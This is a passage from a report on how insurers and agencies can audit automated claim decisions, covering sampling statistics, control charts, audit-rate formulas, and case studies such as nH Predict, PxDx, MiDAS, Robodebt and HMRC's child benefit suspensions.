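### Changing the job or the AI

An insurer that finds careful review too expensive may redesign the job around less effort. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can work carefully at a cost of *c*ᴴ and always produce good output, or make a minimal effort at a cost of *c*ᴸ and produce good output with probability *q*. If the firm pays only for good output and can't charge penalties, careful work requires a wage of at least

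(*c*ᴴ − *c*ᴸ) / (1 − *q*)

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI lowers the cost of both careful work and minimal effort, but lowers the cost of minimal effort more. Suppose good output is worth 100, *q* is 80%, careful work costs 10 and minimal effort costs 6. If the worker has no better option elsewhere, the firm pays 20 for careful work and keeps 80, compared with 74 from a low-effort job. If AI lowers the two costs to 9 and 2, the wage for careful work rises to 35, which leaves the firm 65. The firm therefore offers a low-effort job instead and keeps 78. The worker loses a surplus of 10, and the firm is 2 worse off than before AI.

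According to Fahn and colleagues, this can happen when workers can adopt AI on their own. In claims handling, better AI would probably also raise *q*, because careless reviewers would be right more often. As *q* approaches 100%, the wage needed to keep reviewers careful grows without limit, as in the contracting paradox. An insurer might then have its auditors confirm summaries instead of investigating claims.

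Bastani and Cachon suggest making the AI's failures more predictable. Suppose an AI is wrong on 0.1% of all claims, but every error occurs in the 1% of claims with handwritten invoices. The AI is wrong on 10% of those claims, so a reward of 5 per correct output keeps effort at 0.5. The expected payment falls from 499.75 to about 0.05 per decision, averaged over all claims, and reviewers correct just as many errors.

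Reviewers also need to know where the AI is weak. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from checking or correcting its work, and recommends making inspection faster and easier. In the simple model, halving the cost of effort halves the reward the insurer has to pay, but a tenfold fall in the AI's error rate would more than cancel that saving.

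After an update, the AI may start making errors on claims without handwritten invoices. The insurer would therefore still need to audit a random sample of those claims, which make up the other 99%. Errors there would be too rare for accuracy pay to keep auditors attentive, so the insurer would need to add seeded errors.

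## How much to audit and when to change the amount

The insurer's 2% audit rate has so far been an assumption. Whether it is sensible depends on what a check costs, what an error costs, and how likely the error rate is to change.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers, had a simple rule for inspecting parts from a supplier. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets it out. If inspecting a part costs *k*₁ and a defective part costs *k*₂ to put right later, a factory should inspect every part when

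*p* > *k*₁ / *k*₂

and otherwise inspect none. For claims, suppose a check costs $15 and a missed error costs $3,000. The break-even error rate is 0.5%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking a million decisions costs $15 million and prevents $30 million of losses. If it is wrong 0.3% of the time, the same checks prevent only $9 million.

The rule recommends checking every decision if a random check costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, and checking none if it costs more. It never recommends an amount in between, because each extra check costs the same and prevents the same expected loss as the last.

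If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors, the break-even rate rises to *k*₁ / (*d* × *k*₂), which is 1% if they catch half. If they also wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, and each of those mistakes costs $3,000 too, the rate rises to 2.9%.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each. A defect cost $30 to repair, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing them all wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even error rate was 0.05%, so an actual rate of 0.1% justified checking every transaction.

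The rule works only if the error rate is stable. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argues that a manufacturer can predict tomorrow's output only if the process varies at random around a steady level. Papadakis, an industrial quality supervisor, adds that the rule is valid only if the process is monitored continuously and no batch comes from a period when the process had gone wrong. In several of the factories Papadakis describes, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

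### What a small audit buys

The all-or-none rule doesn't justify a small random audit, but the insurer can use one to check whether the rule's answer still holds. SPC for Excel notes that even "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

Suppose the insurer spreads its million decisions over 50 working weeks, or 20,000 a week, and audits 400 of them each week at a cost of $300,000 a year. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, the AI makes 400 extra errors a week, which together cost $1.2 million. An audit that reveals the problem one week sooner therefore saves enough to cover four years of auditing.

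*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) shows that sampling by itself gives little protection. If a supplier has delivered a million parts with three defects, inspecting 260 parts from the next batch of 1,000 raises the chance that the rest are free of defects only from 99.6% to 99.7%. But when defects are this rare, a single one is strong evidence that something has changed, and Baudin recommends inspecting everything until confidence returns. An insurer whose AI is wrong 1% of the time can't respond this way to every error, because it expects four a week.

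### Whose losses count

Baudin points out that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. When a claim is wrongly denied, the claimant bears much of the cost.

In an earlier example, the insurer denied 50,000 claims a year and 10.5% of the denials were wrong. Checking all of them would cost $750,000. Reviewers who caught half the errors would reverse 2,625 wrongful denials. If going without the treatment harms each patient by $3,000, the checks would prevent $7.9 million of harm. But if each wrongful denial costs the insurer an average of $200 in appeals, complaints and lost customers, an insurer that maximised profit would not check, because the checks would save it $525,000, less than they cost, and it would also have to pay the 2,625 claims.

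The insurer has the opposite incentive with overpayments because it bears the whole loss. Left to itself, it will tend to audit approvals too much and denials too little.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same worry outside insurance. The report, written for NIST, the US standards institute, draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. One participant complained that AI developers and the organisations using their systems lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people. In their guidance, US state insurance regulators do ask for controls in proportion to the potential harm to consumers, according to Insurance Thought Leadership.

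### Rare disasters and repeated small losses

An average cost per error can hide rare, very expensive errors. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $1,000 each and the other costs $2 million because a patient doesn't get urgent surgery. The average is about $3,000. If the error rate is 1%, a million decisions a year will include about ten of the $2 million errors, and a 2% audit will miss all ten in roughly four years out of five. Staff who estimate the average cost from the audit will therefore usually get $1,000, a third of the true figure.

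The insurer should instead apply Deming's rule separately to denials of urgent surgery. With $2 million at stake in each wrong denial, a $15 check by a perfect reviewer is worth the money if more than one denial in 133,000 is wrong. If 1% are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, the insurer could spend up to $10,000 on each check. The reviewer has to check the denial before it takes effect, since an audit a month later may be too late for the patient.

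Small errors that repeat can add up to a large loss that Deming's rule ignores. If a software fault underpays 100,000 claims by $15 each, and a check costs as much as the error it might catch, then under Deming's rule no one would ever check these claims, even though the claimants lose $1.5 million between them. One auditor who spots the pattern can get all 100,000 payments corrected. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that incident reports may miss harm spread over thousands of people, because it isn't visible in any single case. An audit that ignores errors below $50 would also miss this fault, so auditors should record small errors even if they leave them out of the headline rate.

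### A plan that adjusts itself

Harold Dodge, whose work at Bell Labs began the field of acceptance sampling according to CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling*, also designed a plan for goods that arrive in a continuous stream. For claims, it would work like this:

1. Reviewers check every decision until they have seen *i* in a row without an error.
2. They then check only a random fraction *a*.
3. When they find an error, they go back to checking everything.

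In the long run, reviewers who never make mistakes check a share

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

of all decisions. With a clean run of 200 and a fraction of 2%, the plan gives these results:

| AI's error rate | Share of decisions checked | Error rate after checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 5.3% | 0.47% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 3% | 90% | 0.30% |

The error rate after checks peaks at about 1.06%, when the AI is wrong roughly 1.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong more often than that, its errors trigger so much checking that fewer get through.

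This guarantee depends on reviewers noticing errors. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and reviewers catch only half of its errors, they check 30% of decisions instead of 90%. Reviewers who approve everything will soon complete a clean run and then never trigger another full check.

The insurer would also need nearly 200 people for full checking, but its audit team has four. It could run the plan only on small groups of claims, such as denials of physiotherapy. It could instead keep the number of checks the same but tolerate fewer errors after poor results, as a US military purchasing standard usually does. Under that standard, inspectors who reject two of any five consecutive batches must then allow fewer defects in a sample. They may return to the normal limit after accepting five batches in a row.

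### Control charts and the time they take

A control chart plots the share of audited decisions that auditors change each week. Staff calculate the usual level *c* from past weeks and draw an upper limit at

*c* + 3√(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of audits in a week. (A lower limit works the same way.) A point above the limit suggests that something specific has changed, and staff look for the cause. Deming describes the limits as a balance between two mistakes: adjusting a process that should be left alone, and failing to adjust one that needs it.

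The next table shows how long the insurer's 400 audits a week take to reveal a rise in the AI's error rate from 1% to 3%. The right-hand column assumes the auditors from the running example, who catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions.

| | Perfect auditors | Auditors in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions changed, before and after | 1% and 3% | 1.59% and 2.77% |
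| Changes in one week that raise the alarm | 10 | 14 |
| Average wait for the alarm | 1.3 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Average time between false alarms | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |

In 4.5 weeks the AI makes about 1,800 extra errors. At the same 2% audit rate, a smaller insurer with 20,000 decisions a year would need a year to collect 400 audits, so its average wait would be 4.5 years.

The chart can also fail to show the change. If the auditors' detection rate fell from 60% to 20% as the AI's error rate tripled, the auditors would change 1.57% of decisions, almost the same share as before. Deming insists that measurement is a process that has to be stable, so the insurer should also chart its auditors' results on seeded errors.

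A steady chart doesn't prove that the AI's decisions are good, because an error rate of 5% every week will stay inside the chart's limits. In Deming's experience, about 85% of trouble came from the system and 15% from specific causes that a chart can flag. To reduce the system's share, management has to change the system, for instance by rewriting an ambiguous coverage rule.

### Tests that staff can check every day

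With a weekly chart, the insurer has to wait until Friday to check the results. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day is worse, because with enough repeats a false alarm becomes almost certain. Sequential tests allow daily checks while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm.

In one version, perfect auditors keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 3 for each error, because an error is three times as likely at an error rate of 3% as at 1%. They multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for each right decision. They raise the alarm if the score reaches 20, which happens, for example, if they find three errors in the first 17 audits or five in the first 127.

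If the true error rate is still 1%, the expected change in the score is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often staff look and whenever they stop.

If the error rate has risen to 3% when the test begins, perfect auditors need about 270 audits on average to raise the alarm, or three to four working days. The running example's auditors need about 900 audits, or just over two weeks, when the multipliers are adjusted for their mistakes.

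This test suits the launch of a new model version. It works badly after a long quiet period, because a year of good results would leave the score so close to zero that it could take months to recover. The usual solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls lower, a method called a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Resetting the score voids the 5% guarantee, so the insurer needs a higher alarm threshold. If it sets the threshold to give false alarms as rarely as the weekly chart, the auditors in the running example wait an average of about three weeks for an alarm instead of 4.5, and the insurer avoids about 600 errors with no extra audits.

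### Choosing the normal rate

These waiting times allow a rough answer to how much to audit. Suppose an insurer makes *N* decisions a year and suffers *λ* faults a year, each of which raises the error rate by *Δ* until auditors notice it after *m* audits. Auditing costs *Nak*₁ a year, and the extra errors cost *λmΔk*₂ / *a*. The total is lowest when

*a* = √(*λmΔk*₂ / (*Nk*₁))

If such a fault occurs once every five years, raises the error rate by two percentage points and takes 1,200 audits to notice, the best audit rate is about 3.1%. The exact rate hardly matters between 2% and 5%, where the total cost is roughly $1 million a year. At 1% or 10%, the cost is about $1.6 million.

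The number of audits should grow with the square root of the number of decisions. If the insurer's decisions rise fivefold, it should do a little over twice as many audits, and the audit rate should fall to 1.4%. A falling audit rate can therefore be appropriate, but an audit team that stays the same size while decisions rise fivefold is too small. An insurer that counted only its own costs, $200 per error, would choose a rate of 0.8%.

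The formula assumes that the insurer can repair a fault immediately after noticing it, and that nobody else would notice it first. It also leaves out faults confined to one district or type of claim, which take far longer to find. These are reasons to audit more, except where complaints would reveal the fault quickly.

### When to raise the rate

Rao and colleagues say the field has not settled when to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation, or when to stop. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Insurance Thought Leadership rejects any universal audit percentage. It recommends a normal rate that suits the risk and a list of events that automatically increase review. The table below builds on that list.

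| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version or software update | Start a new sequential test and audit more decisions of every type |
| Changed policy rule or data source | Audit the claims that it affects |
| New product, region or group of customers | Audit it as a separate group |
| Spike in complaints or successful appeals | Audit similar decisions that nobody contested |
| Rise or fall in the correction rate | Have second reviewers find out whether the AI or the auditors changed |
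| Unusual mix of incoming claims | Audit the unfamiliar claims first |

Insurance Thought Leadership mentions only a spike in corrections, but a sudden fall deserves the same attention because the auditors may have stopped reading.

Extra audits after an update cost little compared with the errors they can prevent. At 80 audits a day, the running example's auditors need about 11 working days to notice that a new version has tripled the error rate. At 320 a day, they need fewer than three. The additional audits cost about $10,000, and if the new version is faulty, they prevent around 670 errors that would have cost $2 million. The extra audits therefore cover their cost if one update in 200 is this bad.

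The insurer can only react to changes it knows about, and participants in the NIST workshops had trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. A contract that requires notice of every update would help. Rao and colleagues note that verified answers often arrive late or never, but a shift in the types of invoice shows up at once, so statistics on incoming claims can also give an early warning. Such a shift doesn't prove that errors have increased, so auditors still have to check whether they have.

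The insurer also needs evidence before lowering the audit rate again. It could require a fixed number of audits that find no errors, and it should first use seeded errors to confirm that the auditors are still catching mistakes.

### Limiting what the AI may decide

All these schemes accept that most decisions go out unread. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito argues that where errors do severe harm and a person must answer for them, institutions should limit the flow of work so that people can review it properly. If *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* the time each one takes and *C* the reviewers' available time, proper review requires

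*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If the workload grows at a compound rate, hiring only postpones the problem. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones it by 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes capping the hours reviewers work and either queuing the excess cases or limiting submissions. The overload then becomes a visible backlog instead of a hidden decline in review quality. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) had already proposed daily caseload limits, a ban on batch approvals and ceilings on how often reviewers may accept the AI's output.

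A cap gives up much of what automation offers. The insurer's four auditors can review 20,000 decisions a year. If the insurer let the AI decide no more than that, the other 980,000 claims would have to wait or go to staff. Staff who are wrong 4% of the time would make 39,200 errors on those claims, while an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would make 9,800. Naito answers this objection by arguing that growing volume can raise the total number of serious failures even as AI improves. That is a weak reason for a cap when the claims would exist anyway and someone less accurate would decide them.

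Naito proposes the cap only for some fields. *Flow-by-Flow* concerns fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit more work, and excludes caseloads that an institution controls. The earlier paper excludes fields where statistics can verify the results, a category that includes most small insurance claims. Naito's simulation also rests on assumed growth rates. Even with the full set of limits, half of all demand exceeds capacity by the tenth year in the median run. Naito acknowledges that the resulting delays may fall hardest on people with the fewest resources.

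The argument is stronger for the decisions that can hurt claimants most. Ten people could spend twenty minutes on each of the insurer's 50,000 denials. If the insurer barred the AI from issuing more denials than those ten people could read, the other 950,000 claims could still be paid within minutes. If denials exceeded that limit, the insurer would have to hire more reviewers, make claimants wait, or pay the smallest claims without disputing them.

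## What happened when errors went undetected

Five systems in three countries show how much damage errors can do when nobody reads the case files. Two belong to American health insurers and three to public agencies. Only one, UnitedHealth's nH Predict, makes predictions from the records of past patients. The other four use no machine learning, only fixed rules such as comparing two codes or dividing a year's income by 26. They are still relevant to AI because an employee who approves decisions without reading them will miss a bad rule as easily as a bad prediction.

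The two insurance cases are unresolved lawsuits, so many of the claims about them are allegations.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

After leaving hospital, an older patient may need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Software called nH Predict estimates how many days the patient will need. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) filed by the Lokken estate and other plaintiffs. naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the software predicted that patients should be ready to leave, whatever their doctors thought.

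UnitedHealth says that people make these decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the tool's predictions to plan discharges and to help set the dates when they review each stay.

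Those review dates could affect coverage even if no doctor ever sees a prediction. A patient whose stay is reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage a week earlier than one whose stay is reviewed on day 21.

The complaint also alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days (about four hours for a predicted stay of 17 days) and disciplined or fired those who deviated. UnitedHealth denies this. If such a target existed, employees had a reason to agree with the software even when they could see it was wrong, so a low correction rate would not be evidence that it was accurate.

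The predictions would also have looked more accurate than they were. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave around that day, so the prediction will seem correct. Better evidence would come from hospital readmissions and from doctors who read the records without seeing the predicted date.

Nobody has published a reliable count of wrong denials. The complaint alleges a "90% error rate", but Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, notes that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure taken from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

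Even if both figures were right for nH Predict and every appeal reached the right result, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The additional denials weren't necessarily wrong, since the insurer may have approved too much before. But a change that large is a good reason to audit a random sample of denials.

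The news site STAT published an investigation of the software in March 2023, more than three and a half years after UnitedHealth's plans began using it. The lawsuit followed in November. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, according to Healthcare Dive.

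Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, allegedly went home because she could not afford to stay in the facility. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports the lawsuit's claim that she fell three days later and then suffered a severe brain bleed. No court has decided whether the denials caused any of this harm.

The case against UnitedHealth may never establish an error rate. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A jury could decide that without determining whether any patient needed more care.

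The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. These records may reveal more than the verdict, because they could show whether the 1% target existed and whether anyone measured the software's errors.

The court had not certified a class by early September 2026, so the case still formally covered only the named plaintiffs. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date. But in September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others. The plaintiffs want damages that include part of their premiums, according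 to *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx stands for "procedure-to-diagnosis", as InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* explains. The software checks whether Cigna accepts the billed procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, a Cigna doctor signs the denial.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. If those figures are right, the doctors can't have read the patients' records. They would have spent about 100 hours on all the denials, while reviews of twenty minutes each would have taken 100,000 hours.

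Cigna calls the report "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. It also says PxDx covers common, low-cost tests and treatments that patients have already received, so it never stops anyone from getting care. That would limit the harm to patients' health, but a patient could still have to pay the bill.

No one has published how many of the denials were wrong. Many may have been right, because a mismatch between procedure and diagnosis is sometimes a good reason not to pay. The errors would be among patients who had an unusual but valid reason for a test. That reason would be in the medical notes, which take longer than a second to read.

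Appeals were unlikely to expose the practice, because a patient sees only one denial letter and can't tell from it that the doctor signed hundreds of others within minutes. The evidence was in Cigna's internal records. Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer who had helped develop PxDx, cooperated with ProPublica's reporters. ProPublica reported that Cigna had by then used the system for more than a decade.

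In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the resulting lawsuit and let the rest go ahead. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) lists six plaintiffs, but only two remain in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), in which both sides asked for more time in August 2026. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask the judge to certify a class. Cigna denies wrongdoing, and the case had not reached trial when the parties made their August request.

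### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that searched claims for signs of fraud. When an employer's records didn't match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It treated certain answers, or no answer within ten days, as proof of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work.

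A fraud finding required the claimant to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount. Someone accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state collected by seizing tax refunds and wages, and some people first learned of the accusation that way.

MiDAS made many of these findings without any human check. The agency reviewed its own work and reported in 2017 that 85% of 40,195 fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had some involvement. Altogether, the state had made about 44,000 false accusations. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a 44% error rate shows that involving staff was not enough to prevent frequent errors.

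Claimants, their lawyers and journalists exposed the problem. The first major lawsuit came in April 2015, about 18 months after the launch, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that August. Compensating claimants took much longer. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022, years after some claimants had filed for bankruptcy, it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

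### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If someone couldn't explain a difference, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period they had worked, often the whole year, and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year. In the second half, she earns nothing, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 per fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

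Government staff had previously checked such differences and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and required recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips several years old. The government increased its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. Some of these people may have owed something, but an average could not prove it, so the debts were unlawful even where the amount was close to what they owed.

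People complained loudly from late 2016, but the government didn't stop relying on averages until November 2019, when it conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato. It later refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. It linked the scheme to suicides and said there were probably others.

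### Britain's child benefit suspensions

In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, began using travel records to find parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. If the records showed a family leaving the country but not returning, HMRC could suspend the payments and ask the parents to prove that they still lived in Britain.

The records were incomplete. A family from Belfast might fly out of the local airport, return through Dublin and drive home, leaving no record of their arrival in the UK. Other parents had booked flights but never boarded them.

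In a pilot, HMRC compared the travel records with payroll data, which could show that a parent still had a job in Britain. It dropped this check when it extended the scheme. HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 families and later accepted that more than half were still entitled to them.

The Northern Irish news site The Detail and *The Guardian* exposed the problem in October 2025, within about three months of the wider launch. HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check, promised to contact parents before stopping their payments, and repaid families it had wrongly cut off. The total cost of these corrections is not public. A missed payment can leave a family overdrawn or behind on rent even if the money arrives later.

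### Whether a random audit would have helped

| System | Known share of decisions that were wrong | From launch to public exposure | From exposure to a stop or major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Unknown | Over three and a half years | In dispute |
| PxDx | Unknown | More than a decade | In dispute |
| MiDAS | 85% without staff, 44% with staff | About 18 months | About four months |
| Robodebt | All debts that relied only on averages, as a matter of law | About 18 months | Almost three years |
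| Child benefit | More than half | About three months | Weeks |

The errors in the three public benefit cases were systematic, and a very small audit would have been enough to find them. If Michigan had checked ten of its automatic fraud findings at random, and the auditors had recognised only half of the errors they saw, the chance of catching no errors would have been about 0.4%. Auditing one finding in a thousand would have meant reading 40 files, about 34 of which would have contained a wrong finding.

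Michigan would have needed a separate sample of fraud findings, though, because most of the agency's decisions were ordinary payments.

The auditors would also have needed the right reference standard. In Michigan, they would have had to check the file for evidence that the claimant meant to deceive the agency, since a missed questionnaire does not prove intent. An auditor who checked only whether MiDAS had followed its programming would have approved almost every finding.

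The same is true of Robodebt, where the arithmetic was usually correct. If auditors had judged the debts by the government's instructions, a sample of 100,000 would have looked as good as a sample of ten. They would have found the problem only by comparing the averages with payslips or the law. In Britain, auditors who reread the travel record would have confirmed the suspension, but a payroll record or a phone call would often have shown that it was wrong.

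Audits could measure the error rates of nH Predict and PxDx, which the lawsuits have not established. Independent doctors could review 300 random denials from each system, using the full medical records and without seeing the software's output. This would measure each error rate to within six percentage points. At an hour per case, the two audits would take 600 hours of doctors' time, which is very little compared with three years of litigation.

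### When people knew and did not act

More auditing would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt. A government lawyer warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that using averages this way might be unlawful. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings or change the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice also found the method unlawful, and officials never asked the firm to finish the advice.

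Each successful appeal cancelled one debt but left the method in place. An individual reversal can hide a systematic fault if the agency records it as an isolated mistake. The complaint against UnitedHealth over nH Predict similarly alleges that outside reviewers can restore one patient's coverage but cannot change how the insurer decides other cases. It also alleges that the insurer asks for new medical records soon after losing an appeal so that it can deny coverage again. UnitedHealth denies this.

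HMRC also could have known that the travel records were unreliable before it dropped the payroll check. According to figures it later released, about 46% of the families flagged in its pilot still lived in the UK. Both governments learned of the errors early, but they responded differently. HMRC changed the process within weeks of journalists reporting the suspensions, while Robodebt ran for almost three more years after early 2017, when its victims were just as visible.

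Michigan failed mainly at detecting errors. The agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people without checking whether the accusations were true. Appeals gave it some evidence of errors, but it did not review all the findings until after the lawsuits began.

Even a good internal audit can't get errors corrected if managers can shut it down. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) reports that shareholders allege UnitedHealth shut down an audit of its Medicare billing. The audit had allegedly already found $200 million in diagnoses that the medical records did not support, according to *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* (Potter, 2026). This case concerns money that UnitedHealth received from Medicare, not care that it denied.

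### Wrong decisions in the training data

Undetected errors can also affect future decisions if an insurer or agency trains new software on them. Suppose patients need an average of 20 days in a nursing facility, but an insurer stops paying for half of them after 16. If its records include only the days it covered, the average recorded stay is 18 days. A model trained on those records will predict 18 days for patients who need 20, and comparing its predictions with the records won't reveal the mistake.

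There is no public evidence that this happened with nH Predict. The lawsuit may not settle the matter either, because the court ruled that UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the software's data, rules or source code.

Michigan's records would have been even worse for training a fraud model. The automatic findings from 2013 to 2015 labelled 40,195 people as frauds, about 34,000 of them wrongly. If another agency had trained a model on those findings, refunding people's money would not have corrected the model. An agency that reverses a decision therefore also needs to correct the record and retrain any software that learned from it.

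### Faults that audits catch early

These five cases are a biased sample of automated systems. A fault that an audit catches in its first week doesn't lead to a lawsuit or an inquiry report, so the public rarely hears about it. There seems to be no well-documented public example of an insurer's routine random audit catching a serious AI fault soon after launch.

The closest example is the physiotherapy provider's wrong tax number, which the HHS Inspector General found in an audit of Medicare Advantage. One randomly chosen case was enough to expose the fault before it became a scandal, but the audit came from outside the insurer.

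## What the law requires of human review

Laws on automated claims decisions mostly regulate who decides and what a claimant can do afterwards. Some require a human decision-maker or a person who can overrule the software. Others give claimants a right to contest a decision or let regulators demand evidence that the system works. None of the rules below sets a minimum share of decisions that people must audit or of errors that they must catch.

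### A human decision-maker

In California, software may not deny, delay or change a treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers health plans, disability insurers and their contractors, according to the law firm Proskauer.

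California already relied on licensed professionals for these denials before SB 1120, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The law added requirements that the software use the patient's own clinical information and not rely solely on data about a group of patients. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance and let the state inspect it, but the law doesn't specify how often they must review it or how accurate it must be.

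Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* concludes that the law appears to apply before, during and after treatment. It could therefore cover a refusal to pay for a test the patient has already had, but only if the refusal depends on medical necessity. It does not cover a denial for a missing invoice. It also does not cover most health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law largely exempts them from state insurance rules.

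Other states have passed similar laws, but small differences in wording matter. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, so involving a physician may be enough to comply. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, requires a physician to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas forbids an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", and its definition of such a system includes software that only recommends a decision. Read literally, the Texas law might rule out an AI-drafted denial even if a physician studies the whole file before signing.

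Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In guidance from February 2024, the Medicare agency said insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The agency proposed additional rules on AI later that year but left them out of the final regulation in April 2025.

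### The ability to intervene

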